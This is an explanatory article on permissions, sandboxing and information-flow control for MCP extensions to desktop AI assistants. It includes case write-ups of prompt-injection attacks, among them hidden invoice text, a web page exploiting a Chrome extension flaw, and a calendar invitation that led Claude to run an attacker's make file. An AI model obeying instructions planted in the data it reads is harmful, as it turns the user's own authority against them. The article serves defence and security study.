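# Permissions and sandboxing for extensions to desktop AI assistants

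## How extensions connect an assistant to a computer

A desktop AI assistant is a program on a personal computer that sends a user's requests to a large language model and carries out some of the actions the model proposes. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor. The model only produces text, so the assistant needs tools to open files, load web pages or run commands. Some tools are built in, but many come from extensions, which are third-party code or instructions that give the assistant new abilities.

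Most of these extensions use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Olvera (2025) recounts in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* that Anthropic first wanted to let Claude's desktop app reach local files and simple tools, and that other companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, then adopted the protocol. In their July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main programming kits, though this is not a count of users.

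An extension that can open one of a user's files can usually open nearly all of them. Permissions and sandboxing are the two main ways to limit that access.

### The path of one request

A small office task might require an assistant to read a folder of supplier invoices, check one supplier's website and write one spreadsheet of the amounts due.

Three pieces of software take part. The host application is the desktop program that runs the assistant, starts extensions and passes messages between them and the model. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data through the protocol, a tool being one named operation such as reading a file. Inside the host, a small component called a client handles the connection to each server, one client per server. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, trace a request through these parts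 roughly as follows:

1. The user types the request into the host application.
2. The host sends the model the request, the earlier conversation, its own standing instructions and a list of available tools, each with a description that the tool's developer wrote.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the parameters, for instance a file-reading tool and the path of the first invoice.
4. The host passes this call through the client to the MCP server.
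5. The server opens the file, or contacts the website, and returns what it found.
6. The host hands the result to the model, which either picks another tool or writes its answer.

The invoice job repeats steps 3 to 6 many times. Each call is a short piece of structured text containing a method, a tool name and the tool's arguments. Since the July 2026 revision of the protocol, each call also includes the protocol version and the client's supported features, so a server can handle it without a record of earlier calls.

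The model has no direct access to the disk. The host turns the model's text into action, so it is the natural place for a check. Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, the host enforces security policy, obtains the user's consent, and keeps each server from reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers. How well a host does this depends on its developers. Li and Gao installed four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline), compared the model's output with what the host then did, and concluded that the hosts did not independently verify the chosen tool or its parameters. When a model named a tool that no longer existed but still appeared in the conversation history, a host would try to call it anyway.

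### Local and remote servers

A remote MCP server runs on a machine other than the user's. The user gives the host the server's web address, and under the transport rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the host sends each message there as an ordinary web request. The server can use any account or token the user has connected to it, and its operator can see everything the host sends. The server cannot directly access the files on the user's laptop.

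A local server is a program on the user's own computer. The host starts it by running a command with arguments, both listed in the host's configuration file. According to the Model Context Protocol transport page, the host and the program then exchange lines of text over the program's standard input and output. This arrangement doesn't block the program's internet access. In the invoice job, reading the folder and writing the spreadsheet require a local server or a built-in tool, but a local or remote server could check the website.

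Adding a local server therefore means installing software, though it may not look like it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning that people who confuse local executables with remote servers misjudge the privileges involved. Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* require a host that offers one-click setup to show the exact command, untruncated, and get explicit approval before running it, but only recommend running the server in a sandbox.

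### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Desktop operating systems decide most requests for a file by checking which user account the requesting program runs under. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) explain in *Capability Myths Demolished* why designers chose accounts. Each file has an access control list, which names those who may use it, and such lists are hard to maintain if the names keep changing. Because running programs change far more often than user accounts do, the system identifies each program by its user's account. Windows and macOS have since added some checks on individual applications, but they still start with the account.

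A local MCP server that the host starts in the usual way can access whatever the user's account can. This is called ambient authority, which is power a program has because of the account it runs under, not because it was granted for a particular task. When the server requests a file by name, the operating system opens it if the user's account has permission.

The standard objection to this arrangement is that it violates least privilege, the principle that a program or user should hold only the access its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes it among its design principles for protection. Narrow access limits the damage from an accident or an error, and when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. The paper also describes an alternative to the list of names, the capability, which it defines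 as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object it identifies.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows most clearly why a ticket should be better than a list. It describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep statistics on how people used the language. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. When the compiler passed that name to the operating system, the system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

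Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found each inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to files in its own directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were also sensitive, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The engineers did add a way for a program to choose between its own authority and its user's, but they soon met applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which has legitimate power and is induced to use it by someone who lacks that power.

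A capability both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have held one for the statistics file, and each user would have given it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give, and could not have used the compiler's access by supplying only the file's name.

MCP works with names. The call that asks a server to read an invoice contains the file's path as text, and an unsandboxed local server opens that path with the authority of the user's account. Earlier versions of the protocol had a feature called Roots for conveying which folders were in play. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecated it, and developers are now to pass folders as tool parameters, resource addresses or server settings. All of these tell the server where to look, and none of them takes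 away its ability to look elsewhere. (The protocol's documents do use the word "capability", but for the list of features that a client or server supports.)

Remote servers can become confused deputies too. Some connect many client programs to one outside service under a single fixed identity. Once a user approves access, the outside service's login system records that consent in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the login system finds the cookie, skips the consent screen, and sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for access as that user. To prevent this, the maintainers say the server should record which clients each user has approved and ask again for every new one.

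### What the invoice job needs

Least privilege and ambient authority differ clearly on a typical personal computer, as the following comparison shows. The details vary with the operating system and its settings.

| Resource | What the invoice job needs | What the user's account normally gives |
|---|---|---|
| Files to read | The invoice folder | Documents, downloads, synced cloud folders, application data |
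| Files to write | One spreadsheet | Nearly every file the user can change or delete, the invoices included |
| Network | One supplier's website | Any internet address, and often other devices on the local network |
| Credentials | None, or one login for the supplier's site | Keys and access tokens stored in files that the account can read |
| Programs | Something to read invoices and write a spreadsheet | Any program the user can start |
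| Duration | Until the spreadsheet is finished | As long as the server runs, and again each time the host restarts it |

### Permission, scope and isolation

Moving an extension from the right-hand column towards the middle one involves three separate decisions. Permission covers what an extension may ask for and who agrees to it. Scope is how much the grant covers, such as one folder or the whole disk, and whether it allows writing as well as reading. Isolation is the mechanism that enforces the limit when the program tries to exceed it.

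Products often supply one of these but not the others. The approval prompt is the most familiar form of permission. MCP's designers intend the model to call tools on its own initiative, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) tools specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call. The four hosts that Li and Gao examined ask the user by default but also offer a mode that runs tools automatically. Smaller projects are less consistent. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) classified 1,723 host applications from GitHub and found that 90.8% log at least part of what tools do, while only 37.2% make a tool wait for approval. For example, NextChat sends the model's call straight to the tool and records it, while ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user must answer. The study counts projects, not users, so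 it does not measure how many people go without a prompt.

Even a prompt that every user reads with care covers only the message between host and server. If the user approves reading one invoice, a local server's code can open a different file at the same moment, because the approval changed nothing about what the operating system allows. Limiting the program itself takes isolation, and there are four common kinds:

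- A process sandbox is a set of operating-system rules restricting the files, network and system calls available to a running program. It is light, and someone has to write rules that fit the job.
- A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network while sharing the real machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in that kernel can let the program out.
- A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which software called a hypervisor separates from the real machine. It costs more memory and start-up time, and files have to be shared into it deliberately.
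- A WebAssembly runtime executes code in a portable format that has no access to files or network except through functions the runtime supplies. This comes close to Hardy's tickets, but developers must first compile the extension, and the libraries it uses, to that format.

None of these determines how much an extension can access. A VM does little to protect the user's home folder if the entire folder is shared into it. Network access needs a separate limit, called egress control, which restricts where a program may send data and with what credentials. Designers can also give access not to the extension but to a broker, a trusted component that performs permitted requests on the extension's behalf. Miller and colleagues describe a simple related design in which the owner of a resource hands out a forwarder instead of the resource itself, and can later withdraw access by telling the forwarder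 to stop.

### Three threats

How much any of this helps depends on what has gone wrong.

A malicious extension that runs as a local server can copy the user's stored keys without triggering any prompt about tool calls, because it starts running when the host launches it, before the model has called any tool. Li and Gao found several ways for such a server to reach users through the public registries that list them: an attacker can take a developer's access token from a published configuration example, take over an abandoned project name, or register a name that resembles a trusted one. Even an extension whose code is harmless can carry a hostile tool description, which the model reads and which can steer it into using another tool to open a credential file, for example. Li and Gao ran each test five times for each pairing of host and model, which is enough to show that such attacks are feasible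 but not how often they would succeed.

An extension written in good faith can still have a flaw. Suppose the invoice reader checks that a path begins with the invoice folder but overlooks the notation for "one folder up". Anyone who can influence the path can then read files outside the folder. A sandbox that confines the extension to the invoice folder would make this mistake nearly harmless. Such mistakes are not rare. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries, ran their own scanner on the servers from four of them, and reported 833 with exploitable vulnerabilities. Because they did not scan the whole collection, dividing 833 by 67,057 would understate the rate.

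The remaining threat requires neither a malicious developer nor a bug, because an honest extension can pass hostile data to the model. Prompt injection is text that reaches the model as data or as a pasted request and steers it into serving an attacker. For example, an invoice might contain, in tiny white type, an instruction to open the user's tax records and append their contents to the web address of the next page the assistant checks. If the assistant complies, the file reader and the web tool both work as their developers intended, but the assistant, like the compiler, uses the user's authority to carry out someone else's wishes. It also has less information than the compiler had about whose instructions it is following, since the user's words and the invoice's words reach the model as one run of text.

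Narrow scope limits this attack. The access in the middle column of the table excludes the tax records and allows data to be sent only to the supplier's site. But the same invoice could instead contain an instruction to enter a false bank account number in the spreadsheet. A sandbox would allow this because it requires only the access the job needs, which is to read one folder and write to one file. Someone would have to check the spreadsheet against the invoices to catch the change.

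## Claude Desktop Extensions: one-click installation without isolation

Early users of local MCP servers had to install a language runtime such as Node.js, edit a configuration file by hand and resolve package conflicts. In 2025 Anthropic introduced Desktop Extensions, which reduced this to downloading a file, double-clicking it and pressing "Install". The format, first called DXT and now MCP Bundle (MCPB), has since moved to the MCP project, and Model Context Protocol lists Claude Code and MCP for Windows among the other programs that support it. The new packaging made servers much easier to install but did not limit what they can access once they run.

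### From archive to running program

An `.mcpb` file is an ordinary zip archive. It holds the server's code, the libraries that the code depends on, usually an icon, and a file called `manifest.json`, which describes the extension to the host. A manifest for an invented invoice reader could look like this:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": "0.4",
  "name": "invoice-reader",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "description": "Reads supplier invoices.",
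  "author": { "name": "Example Ltd" },
  "server": {
    "type": "node",
    "entry_point": "server/invoices.js",
    "mcp_config": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": [
        "${__dirname}/server/invoices.js",
        "${user_config.allowed_directories}"
      ]
    }
  },
  "tools": [
    { "name": "read_invoice", "description": "Read one invoice" }
  ],
  "user_config": {
    "allowed_directories": {
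      "type": "directory",
      "title": "Allowed directories",
      "multiple": true,
      "required": true
    }
  }
}
```

The `tools` entry gives people an idea of what the extension does before they install it. The `server` entry contains the command that Claude Desktop will run. Claude Desktop builds a settings form from the `user_config` entry and shows a setting of type "directory" as a folder picker. If developers mark a setting as sensitive, such as the key to an online accounting service, Claude Desktop stores its value in the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords and keys.

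When the user opens the file, Claude Desktop shows an installation screen where, according to Anthropic, the user reviews the extension's details and permissions, fills in the required settings, grants permissions and completes the installation. Claude Desktop unpacks the archive and keeps the extension off until every required setting has a value. To launch the server, it replaces the placeholders in the command with the extension's location and the user's settings. If a user named Ana has picked her invoice folder, the command is roughly `node <extension folder>/server/invoices.js /Users/ana/Invoices`.

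After that, the extension runs like any other local MCP server. The keychain protects Ana's accounting key while it is stored, but the running server must receive the key in readable form.

### What the folder setting limits

The folder name at the end of that command is only text, so the server's own code has to read it and refuse requests for files elsewhere. If the developer forgot to write that check, or never meant to, the process still runs under Ana's account and macOS will let it open her tax records. Anthropic's developer guide, *Build an MCPB (Bundled Local MCP Server)*, warns that the manifest has no permissions block, that the server runs with the user's full privileges, and that anyone who wants file or network limits must build them into the tools.

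The check is easy to miss, and the guide's own sample code omits it. The sample server adds the path supplied by the model to the folder the user chose, then opens the result without checking where it leads. With the default folder, Documents, a request for `../.ssh/id_ed25519` would go up one level and return a private key for logging in to other computers, if the user had one there. Directly below the sample, Anthropic tells developers to validate paths and refuse to leave the chosen folder, and it calls a separate security reference mandatory reading. A developer who only copies the sample will ship an extension that lets the user choose a folder but doesn't confine the server to it.

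Users who pick one folder on a permissions screen have good reason to think the extension can't open the others, but whether it can depends on code they will probably never read.

Issue 177 in the MCPB repository proposes a `filesystem_access` field in the manifest. This declaration would be useful even if nothing enforced it. The installation screen could display it, so Ana would learn before agreeing that an invoice reader requests access to her whole home folder. Reviewers could compare it with the code, and administrators could reject extensions that request too much access. It would also make honest developers decide what access their extension needs.

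The declaration alone would not stop a server from opening any file. A malicious developer could declare the invoice folder and read the rest of the disk, and a well-meant server with a bug could still access files outside its declared folder. Users might also trust the declaration too much, as they may already do with the folder picker. To enforce the declaration, a program outside the server has to read it and restrict the server's process accordingly, as the research prototype AgentBound does.

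### Roots and the argument over their removal

Anthropic's guide also suggests that developers check whether the host supports Roots before they rely on a setting in the manifest. That advice is now dated, because the July 2026 revision deprecated Roots, the folder-listing feature.

Under Roots, the host keeps a list of folders, typically the project that the user has open. A server can request the list by sending `roots/list`, and the client replies with addresses such as `file:///Users/ana/Invoices`. The protocol does not enforce the list, so a server can ignore it or never request it.

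Some of the confusion about Roots comes from the specification. The June 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol said that Roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate", which sounds like an enforced limit. But the same page said only that servers "SHOULD" respect those boundaries, and in technical standards "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, while "MUST" marks a requirement. An explanatory page from Model Context Protocol (2025) more clearly described Roots as a means of coordination and "not a security boundary", since servers run code that the client cannot control. Roots could help a trusted server avoid accidents, but for security the page directed readers to file permissions and sandboxing by the operating system. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) later described them as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism".

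Model Context Protocol's proposal to deprecate Roots argued that few clients and servers used the feature, that it was less useful because servers did not have to respect it, and that alternatives such as tool parameters and server settings conveyed the same information more explicitly. The proposal also claimed a small security gain, because a list of roots reveals some of the user's disk layout to a server. Roots will stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the July 2026 release. Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, *Provide roots*, names no replacement feature for use after that.

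Some security specialists objected. Two months before the release, Pik (2026) argued in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* that the protocol was losing its "one structural enforcement point" and that file limits would depend on each server's developer. Pik is a product manager at Backslash Security, which sells software for monitoring AI agents on employees' computers.

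Roots enforced nothing, which undermines this argument. The operating system would open any file that the account could open, whatever the list contained, so file limits already depended on each server's developer. In one of Pik's examples, an agent assigned to produce a usage report opened 340 other files, including credential stores. In another, an agent reading logs found database passwords and payment keys and sent them to an outside address. By Pik's account, these incidents happened before the new revision, when Roots were still fully supported, so the feature had not prevented them. Pik also expected that Roots could not survive the removal of the protocol's opening handshake. The July revision removed the handshake but kept Roots working by having clients declare their support on each request.

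Replacing Roots with a "folder" parameter still creates a narrower problem. The host supplied the list of roots, but the model fills in tool parameters, so the model chooses the folder and prompt injection can influence that choice. A folder set in the server's configuration doesn't have this weakness, because the user picks it before the model reads anything. *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) includes a developer checklist that covers both whether a server accepts its allowed paths when it starts and whether the host, a gateway or a sandbox enforces file policy. If only the first is true, restricting file access depends entirely on how well the server checks paths.

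### Path checks inside the server

Checking paths correctly is hard, and even Filesystem, one of the protocol's reference servers, failed to do it. The server lets an assistant read, write and list files inside directories that the user names when the server starts. Beber's *EscapeRoute* describes two ways to escape those directories. Both exploit the difference between comparing the text of a path and working out where the path leads.

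Suppose the allowed folder is `/Users/ana/Invoices`. A text-prefix check tests whether the requested path begins with those characters. A sounder check first resolves the requested path to its real location by following any links and "go up one folder" steps, then compares the result with the allowed path, folder by folder.

| Requested path | Text-prefix check | Resolved paths, compared folder by folder |
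|---|---|---|
| `/Users/ana/Invoices/march.pdf` | Allows | Allows |
| `/Users/ana/Invoices-payroll/salaries.csv` | Allows | Refuses |
| `/Users/ana/Invoices/../Taxes/2025.pdf` | Allows | Refuses |
| `/Users/ana/Invoices/latest`, a link to `/Users/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Allows | Refuses |

The Filesystem server resolved any ".." steps in a path before checking it, so it would have refused access to the tax file. But the check was a plain "starts with" test, so it would have allowed access to the payroll folder, which is beside the invoice folder and whose name begins with the invoice folder's name.

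The link in the last row got through for a different reason. The server's code followed each link to its target and raised an error if the target was outside the allowed directories. If a file didn't exist yet, there was no target to look up, so the code checked the parent folder instead. But the code that handled missing files also caught the "outside the allowed directories" error. It then checked the folder containing the link, which was allowed, and approved the request.

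With a link in place, the server could read or write any file its account could access. Beber used this to write a small file into the folder of programs that macOS starts at login. The Calculator opened the next time the user logged in, but an attacker could have started a different program. The attack required someone to create the link first, and in Beber's demonstration another, less privileged user of the same Mac did so. Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and version 2025.7.1 fixed them about three months later. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), a public vulnerability record, rates the link flaw's severity 7.3 out of 10.

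Every developer who wants to limit an MCP server to certain folders has to write this check or reuse an existing one. An operating-system sandbox would apply one implementation to all servers, and it would have contained both of the flaws Beber found. A path check does little against other kinds of flaws, such as those in three of Anthropic's own extensions.

### A quotation mark in a web address

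Koi Security found command injection flaws in Anthropic's Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes extensions, which together had more than 350,000 downloads. In command injection, a program inserts outside text into a command without preventing that text from being run as code. All three extensions controlled Mac applications through AppleScript, the scripting language built into macOS. To open a web page, the Chrome extension inserted the address between two quotation marks in a line of AppleScript. If the address itself contained a quotation mark, that mark would end the quoted text early, and macOS would treat what followed as further commands. AppleScript can run shell commands, so an attacker could use the flaw to run any program.

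In Koi's scenario, a user asks Claude a harmless question about where to play a sport in Brooklyn. Claude searches the web and reads a page controlled by an attacker, which contains an instruction to open a specially written address in Chrome. Claude passes the address to the extension, and the attacker's script runs. Koi proved that the flaw exists by having each extension run a shell command that created a file on the test machine, but it gave no figure for how often Claude would obey the instruction on the page.

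Koi reported the flaws on 3 July 2025, and Anthropic rated them 8.9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Version 0.1.9, released on 28 August, escapes the text properly, so a quotation mark in an address stays part of the address. Koi confirmed the fix on 19 September and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

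Programmers have known about command injection for decades, and the fix was small, but the damage could have been large because the extensions ran outside a sandbox. The Chrome extension only needed to control a browser, yet its process had all of the user's ambient authority, as did any shell it started. The attacker's script could therefore read login keys and cloud credentials, copy browser cookies, install a program that would survive a restart, and send whatever it found to any address on the internet. Koi contrasted this with Chrome's own extensions, which run inside a sandboxed browser process.

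A sandbox around the Chrome extension would not have fixed the bug, and an attacker could still have made the browser open unwanted pages. But a sandbox that stopped the extension from starting a shell or opening files in the home folder would have kept the attacker from reaching the keys. Escaping the text fixes only this bug, and the next one could do as much damage. The calendar disclosure of February 2026 also showed that an attack can use extensions in combination without relying on a mistake inside any one of them.

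### Review and administrators' controls

Anthropic's main safeguards govern which extensions people install. At launch, it offered a directory inside Claude Desktop and said its staff would review submissions for quality and security so that users wouldn't have to vet code themselves. Such review can keep out some malicious or careless extensions, but it doesn't guarantee against bugs, since the three extensions in which Koi found flaws were at the top of the directory. According to an Anthropic help article, directory extensions also update automatically by default, while users must install new versions of privately shared bundles themselves. A fix like version 0.1.9 therefore reaches directory users much faster.

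In July 2025, Anthropic documented additional controls for organizations, which could use system policies to turn extensions off, block the public directory, point Claude Desktop to their own directory, or require a cryptographic signature before installation. A signature lets the host check who signed a bundle and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the code is safe.

Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can also turn on an allowlist. According to Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist*, Claude Desktop then deletes existing extensions from members' computers, and members can install only approved ones and can no longer drag in bundle files. The allowlist does not protect against someone altering an extension's files after installation. Policies on the individual machine take precedence over the allowlist, as Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for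 Claude Desktop* explains, so it has no effect if an administrator has disabled extensions through those policies.

These controls let a company decide which extensions are allowed, but they don't isolate an extension or limit what it can access. Approving an extension doesn't reduce its access to an employee's files. Anthropic has been more cautious with Claude Desktop on third-party (3P), an edition in which administrators supply the connectors and plug-ins through managed configuration. It changed the default in that edition so that desktop extensions no longer load unless someone enables them.

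### The preference for remote servers

Anthropic now steers developers away from bundles, though its documentation has been inconsistent about how far. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Build a desktop extension with MCPB* calls bundles the "secondary distribution path" and recommends remote servers, but still invites developers to submit finished bundles to the directory. The help article on extensions contains the same invitation. The current version of the guide withdraws it. Extension listings in the directory are deprecated, and the directory "no longer accepts MCPB submissions", wording that shows this version is the later one. Users can still install a bundle obtained elsewhere by double-clicking it, dragging it into the window or choosing it in the settings. A developer who wants a directory listing must build a remote server or put the local server inside a plug-in, a package that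 can combine several kinds of extension.

A remote server is the better choice for many extensions, though it is somewhat less private. Anthropic tells developers that an extension that only connects to an online service gains nothing from running on the user's computer. Extensions that have to read Ana's invoice folder, control an application on her Mac or work offline will still run locally.

Moving extensions into plug-ins changes their packaging but does not in itself isolate them. Kapner (2026) warns in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that installing a plug-in for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, gives third-party code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables. Kapner found no central vetting in the plug-in marketplace, no code signing, and no sandbox for running code.

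## The calendar disclosure of February 2026: what happens when extensions are combined

On 9 February 2026 the browser security company LayerX reported that a Google Calendar entry could make Claude Desktop run an attacker's code. The attack used one extension that read the calendar and another, Desktop Commander, that ran commands on the user's computer. Both extensions worked as their developers intended, and neither had a bug like the unescaped quotation mark in the Chrome extension.

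LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a calendar event named "Task Management" that contained instructions to download code from a GitHub repository into a folder and then execute the make file. A make file is a list of commands for building software, and whoever writes it can include any command. The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events "and then take care of it for me". Claude treated these instructions as the task and carried them out through Desktop Commander.

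LayerX scored the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and said it affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. It did not explain how it counted them or say how many of those users had connected both a calendar and an extension that can run commands. It also called the attack reliable without saying how many times it had tested it. LayerX had searched for event text that worked, so its success shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed with a different event or a more specific request.

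### What had to be in place

Claude Desktop cannot run code in its default installation, as the security company behind Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* pointed out. Its analysis and Anthropic's statements together give five conditions for the attack:

- The user has turned on the Google Calendar connector, which is off by default, and signed in to Google.
- The user has separately installed Desktop Commander or another extension that can run commands.
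- The user has allowed that extension's tools to run without a prompt.
- The attacker has placed an event in the user's calendar, for example by sending an invitation.
- The user asks Claude to read the calendar and act on what it finds.

The last condition fits poorly with LayerX's term "zero-click". The user doesn't have to click on anything in the event, but does have to type the request that starts the attack. Geordie AI rated the calendar attack 7.6 to 8.0 and contrasted it with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a common logging library, which scored 10 because an attacker could run code on a server with no human involvement. Roy Paz, who wrote the disclosure, defended its score of 10 in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, saying he had used versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the scale. The lower score seems the better fit. For a given user,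 though, the risk depends mostly on whether an extension that can run commands is installed and allowed to run without asking.

Geordie AI noted that servers configured by hand carry the same risk as one-click extensions, and that easy installation mainly makes people more likely to accumulate a dangerous combination.

### The dispute over responsibility

LayerX called the attack a trust boundary violation. Strangers can write to a user's calendar, and Desktop Commander can do nearly anything the user can. LayerX saw no legitimate reason for text to pass from one to the other unless the user had knowingly agreed at least once. It advised against using MCP connectors on systems where security matters.

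Anthropic declined to make a change and told LayerX that the attack fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Its spokesperson said that the targeted user must have installed these tools intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts". In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), she said that the user's configuration and the computer's existing controls set the security boundary, and advised the same caution as with any third-party software. According to LayerX, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, Anthropic also declined because it had designed Claude to combine extensions freely, and a fix would make Claude less useful.

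Outside specialists disagreed with one another. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, told CSO Online that chaining actions is the whole purpose of an agent, so companies should control which extensions they deploy. Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, answered that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then shipped desktop extensions without one. Paz added that in his tests Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet had asked for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction, a comparison that rests on his own account.

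Anthropic was right that the user had installed both extensions and waived the prompts. But caution at installation would not have helped much, because even a thorough review of Desktop Commander would have found a program that runs commands, as advertised. The user who waived its prompts was presumably thinking of commands they would ask for themselves, but the waiver also covered commands in someone else's invitation. LayerX overstated its case by calling this a violation. By LayerX's own description, Claude Desktop had no fixed safeguard between the calendar and the command runner, so there was no boundary to violate. The two companies disagree over whether Anthropic should have built such a safeguard.

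Geordie AI considered three ways to prevent this kind of attack and found a serious problem with each. Stopping Claude from chaining tools would remove much of the product's value, separating privileges would break legitimate jobs that act on outside data, and blocking prompt injection would require a dependable defence, which nobody has.

### Eight permissions, fifteen flows

Suppose Ana, the user with the invoice folder, connects five sources of text that other people can write: her calendar, her email, web pages, shared documents and a team chat. She also enables three sensitive actions: running commands, sending email and changing files. She considers each of the eight separately and finds it reasonable.

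The assistant holds all eight at once, so it has the combined access of its extensions, and text from any source can lead it to take any action. With *r* sources and *s* actions, there are *r* × *s* direct flows from a source to an action, which in Ana's case is 5 × 3 = 15. A fourth action would add five more flows, and a sixth source would add three.

Ana wants some of these flows. She may ask the assistant to save figures from an email into a spreadsheet, or to send a colleague a summary of a web page. She has probably never considered the flow from calendar to command line, and nothing leads her to when she grants permissions one extension at a time. She could require approval for every command, which would have given her a chance to stop LayerX's attack. But she would also have to approve the commands she had requested herself, and people pay less attention to prompts when they see more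 of them.

Fifteen is also an undercount of the ways outside text can cause harm. The assistant might copy a sentence from a web page into Ana's notes and a week later treat it as her own writing. Or an attack might involve three extensions, if an invitation that arrives through one contains an instruction to read a private file through a second and email it through a third.

Isolating each server would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack. The calendar server only has to read the calendar for the attack to work, so its sandbox would have nothing to block. A command runner confined to one project folder could still run the attacker's code in that folder.

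Ana could decide on each of the fifteen flows separately. Information-flow control requires only eight decisions, a label for each source and a requirement for each action. A general rule then determines which flows are allowed.

### Labelling data by origin

The method is much older than language models. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do and why, connects it to Denning's 1976 work on regulating how information moves between users and programs. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues adapt it to agents that call tools. Their version, developed at Microsoft, has three steps.

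1. **Label.** When a tool returns data, the software around the model attaches two labels according to where the data came from. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label records who may read it. Ana's own request is trusted, and the text of an invitation from outside is untrusted.
2. **Carry.** Anything the model has read might have influenced what it writes, so its output receives the combined label of everything in its context. Trusted combined with untrusted gives untrusted. Lists of readers combine by intersection: if A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text based on both.
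3. **Check.** Before each tool call, ordinary program code compares the labels with a policy. One policy permits a consequential action only if the request for it is trusted. Another permits sending data only if every recipient may read it.

An output based on inputs with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ has the label ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ, where ⊔, called a join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as every input's label.

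The check does not depend on recognizing an attack, so clever wording in an invitation does not affect it. It can also prevent ordinary mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who should not have them yet, has emailed him to ask about sales. After the agent reads both messages, only Alex is on both lists of readers, so the agent may not reply to Marco on its own.

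The guarantee covers only data that tools pass along directly, so an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about private data. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every outward action once the agent had read anything secret.

In practice, the basic scheme is limited because labels only get more restrictive. Once an agent reads one untrusted email, its whole context is untrusted and every later command is suspect, even one the user plainly asked for. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let an agent use outside text without the main model reading it.

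### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL separates control flow (the sequence of steps the agent takes) from data flow (the material passing between those steps). According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, this restricts how far outside data can influence the agent's behaviour. A custom Python interpreter applies the security rules, according to Ntousakis (2026) in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*. The assistant's developers would therefore have to change how it runs its plans, which makes CaMeL harder to add to an existing desktop program than a filter between the host and its servers.

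FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, keeps the usual loop of model and tools but hides untrusted results from the main model. If a tool returns three emails, the main model sees only a placeholder such as `#read_emails_0`. It can forward the emails without reading them by passing the placeholder to another tool. To summarize them, it sends the placeholder to a second model that has no tools and gets back another placeholder.

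Some jobs require the main model to use information from the text. For example, the user may ask for a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting. FIDES can have the second model check each email and restrict its answer to yes or no. A hostile email could make that answer wrong, but a single yes or no cannot carry a new instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. They paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment and placed the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read. They assumed the attacker knew which tools the agent had. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with results averaged over five runs.

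There were 152 successful attacks against a plain agent with no protection. A defence called Tool Filter, in which the model starts by discarding all tools except those it predicts it will need, reduced that to 20. FIDES with its policy checks switched off still allowed 21, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or against a plain agent that only carried labels and checked them.

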